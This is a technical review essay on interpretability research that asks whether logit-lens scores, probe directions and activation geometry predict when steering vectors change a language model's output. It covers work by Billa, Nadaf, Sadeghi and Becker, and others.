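Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, bases the forecast on the logit lens. For each concept, Billa collects prompts with a known next word, such as "Japan is located in", which calls for "Asia". A layer's score is the share of prompts on which the lens ranks the correct token first in the whole vocabulary:

$$A_\ell = \frac{\text{prompts on which the correct token ranks first at layer } \ell}{\text{all prompts}}.$$

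If the correct token ranks first on 41 of 100 prompts, the layer scores 0.41. This test of alignment is strict because the correct token's inner product with the activation must exceed every other token's.

Billa then takes the mean activation on prompts with a given answer, such as "Asia", and subtracts the mean activation on the other prompts. Billa adds this difference to the activations on the other prompts and measures how much the probability of "Asia" rises.

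The main test used 24 concept families, each with two possible answers, such as "metal" and "wood", about 22 items per answer, and four prompt templates. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, families with a higher peak score tended to have a larger maximum gain in probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, for example, "Europe" against "Asia" peaked at 0.41 and gained 20 percentage points, while "ancient" against "modern" scored zero and gained nothing. Scores from one model also predicted gains in another, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and gains in Llama-3.1-8B.

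Much of the correlation comes from families that hardly respond to steering. In Gemma-2-2B, half of the 24 families had peak scores below 0.1, and none of these gained more than 2.4 percentage points. Among the other 12, the correlation was only 0.52. "Plant" against "animal" had the second-highest score and gained 4 points, while "solid" against "liquid" scored less than half as high and gained 15. The correlation above the 0.1 threshold was similarly weak in Pythia-2.8B (0.50) but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models, each with 10 to 14 families. The score is therefore good at identifying families that will barely respond, and in some models it also ranks the others well.

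The families' uniform design also matters. Billa first tried five less similar families: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies. Comparing steerability across them gave a correlation of only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Billa attributes this to differences in prompt format, number of possible answers and size of the target group (3 to 74 prompts). That is plausible, but a researcher comparing how easily deceit and politeness can be steered faces the same differences. Every answer also had to be a single token, which rules out most behaviours that people want to steer.

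Choosing a layer by its score gave only a small benefit over always steering late. Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the score and the gain had correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 within each of the five core families, but both tend to rise with depth. After controlling for depth, the correlation over all 130 combinations of layer and family was 0.51, so the score contains some information beyond depth. However, always steering at the second-to-last layer gave the same gain as steering at the layer picked with the lens for three families, and 92% and 79% of that gain for the other two. Billa also had to exclude the last layer by hand, because it would otherwise have been picked for geography, where steering at that layer had almost no effect.

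The tuned lens was worse for choosing the layer to steer at, although it is better at predicting the model's output. For three of the five families, steering at the layer chosen with it gave less than half of the best possible gain.

### Three regimes and a linear premise

Billa also trained a small network at each layer to correct the activation before multiplying it by the output matrix. If the corrected activation gives the right answer, Billa concludes that the layer contains the concept, even if the logit lens doesn't show it. The two measurements together define three regimes.

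| Corrected activation | Logit lens | Billa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Wrong answer | No method can steer the concept here |
| Right answer | Wrong answer | A difference of means fails, but nonlinear methods may work |
| Right answer | Right answer | A difference of means works |

For sequences such as the days of the week, the corrected activation gave over 90% of the right answers at layer 5, while the lens gave none before layer 18. The middle regime is doubtful, however, because the correcting network can learn answers during training. On geography prompts, the network reached 100% accuracy, although the model itself answered only 60% correctly.

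One demonstration fits the forecast. Steering Gemma-2-2B towards "Paris" had no effect at layer 13, where the lens score was zero. At layer 22, where the score was 0.20, steering made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

To explain why the score works, Billa treats the rest of the model as approximately linear. With $C$ for the final normalisation followed by the output matrix, the premise is

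$$C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d).$$

If this holds, the effect of adding the direction $d$ depends on $C(d)$, the scores that $d$ alone would give each token. Steering towards "Asia" then works if "Asia" ranks highly in $C(d)$.

Normalisation alone is enough to make the equation fail. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the direction, at right angles to it, has length 1. In their sum, the direction has a tenth of the activation's weight. The right-hand side of the equation normalises both to the same length, which makes the direction's relative weight ten times too large. The equation still shows which tokens the direction favours, but the size of the effect is wrong.

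The omitted layers are a more serious problem. In Gemma-2-2B, only one layer follows layer 24, so omitting it may do little harm. At layer 4, the premise omits 21 layers. Shafran and Geva also found that the best direction for a concept in early layers differs almost completely from text to text.

Billa's data only partly support the explanation. According to the argument, the target token's score in $C(d)$ should be a more direct measure than the lens score. But it correlated with the gain at 0.73 to 0.84, slightly less than the lens score did, possibly because the lens score also reflects whether the model can do the task at all. On core prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered wrongly, the lens ranked the right answer first at most 17% of the time.

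Odd and even numbers fit the explanation better. They had a moderate lens score of 0.27, but $C(d)$ ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens, and steering raised its probability by less than one percentage point. Gender is a less convincing exception. Billa reports its gain as 1.2 points in one place and 15 in another. Billa attributes the low figure to "she" already having a probability of about 40%, which left little room for an increase, but a given rise in the logit adds the most probability when a token is near 50%.

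### Initial alignment and coordinate swaps

Anthropic's coordinate swaps provide further evidence that initial alignment predicts success. For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 16 kinds of prompt, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. The country prompts asked for facts such as the capital of France or the language most people speak there. The researchers swapped the lens direction for France with the one for China, for example, at every position through a band of middle layers. A swap succeeded if the new concept's answer became the most likely output, which happened in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength.

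The cosine similarity between the unaltered activation and the lens direction for the original item was highest for countries, where 42 of 48 swaps succeeded, and lowest for number words, where none of 48 did.

Part of this link is built into the method, because the size of the push in a swap depends on how much of the original concept the activation contains minus how much of the new one. If neither of two activations contains any of the new concept, one with 0.3 of the original gets a tenth of the push that one with 3 gets. Low initial alignment makes the intervention weaker, whether or not the model depends on the concept. The failures fit this explanation, because the model typically kept its original answer while the new one often moved up the ranking. A test that used the same size of push for every concept would show whether initial alignment matters for any other reason.

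For number words, Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may compute with small numbers in a form that lens directions don't cover, or it may use a similar representation that doesn't line up with the directions for the number tokens. In the second case, a better direction could make the swaps work. Swapping "42" for "63" did change the result of the arithmetic problem described earlier, so number directions can affect the output in some tasks.

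High initial alignment doesn't guarantee success either, since the model continued the Spanish passage in Spanish even after the swap to French. The cosine may help compare concepts within one kind of question, but it can't show whether the model will use a concept in a different task.

### Steering where the lens finds no answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected the logit lens to fail when steering failed, but found the opposite pattern. The study used function vectors, which are differences of means that represent a task rather than an answer. To build one for capital cities, Nadaf compared activations after correct examples of countries and their capitals with activations after incorrect ones. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model name the capital of the country in the prompt.

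Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, past tenses and first letters, with eight prompt templates each. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Steering passed if the steered model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time at the best layer and strength. The lens passed if, at some layer, the right token was in its top ten on more than 10% of the unsteered prompts.

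| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

Steering worked in 95% of the cases where the lens found the answer (58 of 61) and in 91% of those where it didn't (10 of 11), so the lens barely predicted success. The gap between steering and lens accuracy was widest on two tasks. On capitals, the Llama base model reached 88% accuracy with steering at layer 4, but the lens never found more than 5.6% of the answers. On first letters, the instruction-tuned Llama reached 96% with steering, compared with 4.7% for the lens.

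The ten cases of steering without a readable answer are weaker evidence than they appear. Even after successful steering on capitals, the logit lens recovered at most 7.8% of the answers in the Llama base model. That is puzzling, because the lens reproduces the model's own ranking of next tokens at the last layer, so it would have shown "Paris" if steering had made that the next token.

A likely explanation is that the two tests count answers differently. For most tasks, a steered reply passed if it contained the right answer anywhere in a short text, while the lens test required the answer to be the next token. A reply beginning "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but could fail the lens test. The steering test is especially lenient on the first-letter task, since a reply that only repeats "apple" contains an "a". The table also lists only four steering failures, although ten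 of the 72 combinations averaged below 10% accuracy across templates.

The difference in layers is firmer evidence. On Llama, function vectors for past tenses, plurals and capitals worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the lens showed correct answers only at layers 28 to 32. With steering, every model reached more than 80% accuracy on past tenses and plurals. Choosing the layer with the highest lens score would have meant steering near the end of the network, when steering worked best near the start.

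A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an early activation has one entry for the country and another that is 1 if the task is to name a capital, and the later layers compute the answer from both. Adding 1 to the task entry produces "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy. The same vector works in both cases, so it cannot itself point towards "Paris" or "Rome", and a lens that skips the later layers cannot reveal the answer.

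Nadaf reaches a similar conclusion, that function vectors are instructions rather than answers. The study applies the output matrix directly to the vectors, a method called the logit lens, and finds that even vectors with over 90% accuracy give high scores to meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber". But the logit lens often gives nonsense in early layers, so the vectors could still have a readable meaning in other coordinates. A tuned or Jacobian lens would be a fairer test.

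Billa and Nadaf can both be right about their own directions. Billa's vector for "Asia" makes one word more likely whatever the prompt, and it works near the output, where few layers remain to transform it. Nadaf's vector for capitals changes which computation the model performs, so it works early, where the later layers can still carry out the task. Their results do conflict over Billa's general rule that a difference of means fails in layers where the lens score is near zero, because function vectors are differences of means and work best in those layers. The rule may hold for directions that represent a particular answer but not for those that represent a task.

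Nadaf also tested whether the cosine between two function vectors predicts success when a vector from one template steers prompts in another. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in accuracy, and adding the cosine explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. The model's accuracy without steering or examples predicted steered accuracy better (correlations of 0.73 to 0.87). Some of this correlation is automatic, since steered accuracy includes questions the model would have answered correctly anyway.

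### Directions that detect and directions that steer

The direction that best detects a concept at a given layer may not steer the model well. Billa's probes classified the core families with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a continuous range of directions:

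$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the two groups, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the covariance counts. In the earlier example, the averages differed by (2, 2) and the two entries had variances of 1 and 4. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula gives the direction of the best classifier, (2, 0.5). As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns towards the difference of means. At 2.5, the average variance, it is proportional to (2, 1.08).

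The researchers tested the directions given by 13 values of $\lambda$, and the difference of means itself, on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same KL divergence, so that no direction would look better just because it disturbed the model more.

Detection worked best with $\lambda$ near the average variance. There, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best much closer to the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best region for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best region for detection. The best detector steered sentiment about as well as the difference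 of means did, but for truthfulness it had 21–64% of the difference of means' effect on the margin between the true answer and the best false one.

A classifier gives little weight to noisy entries, even if the concept shifts them, so steering with the classifier's weight vector leaves out part of the change that normally comes with the concept.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the "predict/control discrepancy", a term from earlier work. They tested interventions on simple concepts, such as references to Paris, with 210 open-ended prompts and four models of up to 8 billion parameters. Interventions based on the logit and tuned lenses generally worked better than those based on probes and sparse autoencoders. The researchers suspect that probes pick up accidental correlations and that many autoencoder features are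 mislabeled. When they took the coherence of the text into account, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) recommends choosing sparse autoencoder features by their effect on the output. A feature that is active on texts about Paris does not necessarily make the model write about Paris.

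### The angle between detection and control

If detecting and steering directions differ, the angle between them might predict how hard a behaviour is to steer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues tested this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), using Gemma 2-2B-it and questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The difference between the groups' mean activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

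The researchers then built two directions from the output matrix. The detection direction adds the vectors of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracts those of confident ones such as "The". The refusal direction adds the vectors of words such as "cannot" and subtracts those of words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. The researchers interpret this as a stable sign of the gap between detection and control.

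The word lists suggest a simpler explanation. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. Each list of added or subtracted words has five entries for detection and four for refusal. If all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{10}{25}}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{16}}} \approx 0.11.$$

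Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine does not forecast steerability. Their comparison case was the habit of wrapping JSON, a data format, in code-block markers. One vector from the output matrix detected this habit, and adding the vector stopped it on all 32 test prompts. But the cosine between that vector and a difference of means for the same habit was also near zero. The cosine was therefore as low for this behaviour, which they could control completely, as for one they could control only partly.

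They also tried turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one wrongful refusal among 55 real questions. The turn's contribution is unclear because, in a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, steering at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced refusal rates of 80% to 90%, compared with 60% without steering.

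### Predicting which behaviours and prompts respond

The separation between positive and negative examples is more useful for comparing behaviours than for choosing a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studies difference-of-means steering vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose examples were further apart along the steering vector.

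Steering was also more reliable when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs differ by (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with it. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) give the same steering vector, but it describes neither pair well, since each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability across model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

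These results are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's. When every behaviour's direction is computed as a difference of means, good separation suggests that one direction captures the behaviour well. When a researcher instead searches for the direction that best separates one behaviour's examples, the search favours entries with little noise, which may not have much influence on the output. The exact direction may also matter less than the behaviour. The study of 36 behaviours compared vectors from seven types of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall and tended to succeed on the same behaviours.

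*Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoder features tend to steer less well when their directions lie close to those of other features. Measuring how strongly features' activity is correlated added little to the prediction, but this was a weak test because 59 of the 75 features in one analysis were never active on the reference texts.

Such measurements can rank behaviours or features, but a vector that works on average may still fail on a particular prompt. The model's uncertainty about its answer may better predict whether steering will work on that prompt. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models factual questions and steered them towards "don't know" replies. They also sampled five further answers to each question and looked at the questions where every answer was wrong. Steering raised the share of "don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three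 models when the original answer appeared at most twice in the samples, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points when it appeared at least four times.

The concept direction was the same for both groups of questions, so the large difference came from the prompts. Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text also moved the uncertain answers more, though by only 7, 9 and 1 points. This fits the three-factor account, in which a concept gains little probability when the model gives something else a high probability.

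### Probes restricted to influential directions

Shafran and Geva used their capacity factor to build better directions in advance. For each concept, they measured how sensitive the output was to changes in the activation, averaged this over a set of training texts, and found the 128 directions with the most influence. They then trained a linear probe, which they call a causal probe, that could use only those directions, about 3% of the activation's dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B.

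Median detection accuracy was 93.8% for ordinary probes and 90.4% for causal probes. To compare steering, the researchers generated text from 16 neutral openings and had a language model rate the text's fluency and how strongly the text expressed the concept. The median improvement in the combined score was 118% for Gemma-2-9B, 57% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Most of the information a probe needs is therefore available along directions that also influence the output, but ordinary training does not favor those directions. The improvement is over ordinary probes, which are a weak baseline for steering. Causal probes often did no better than a plain difference of means, which requires neither derivatives nor a trained classifier.
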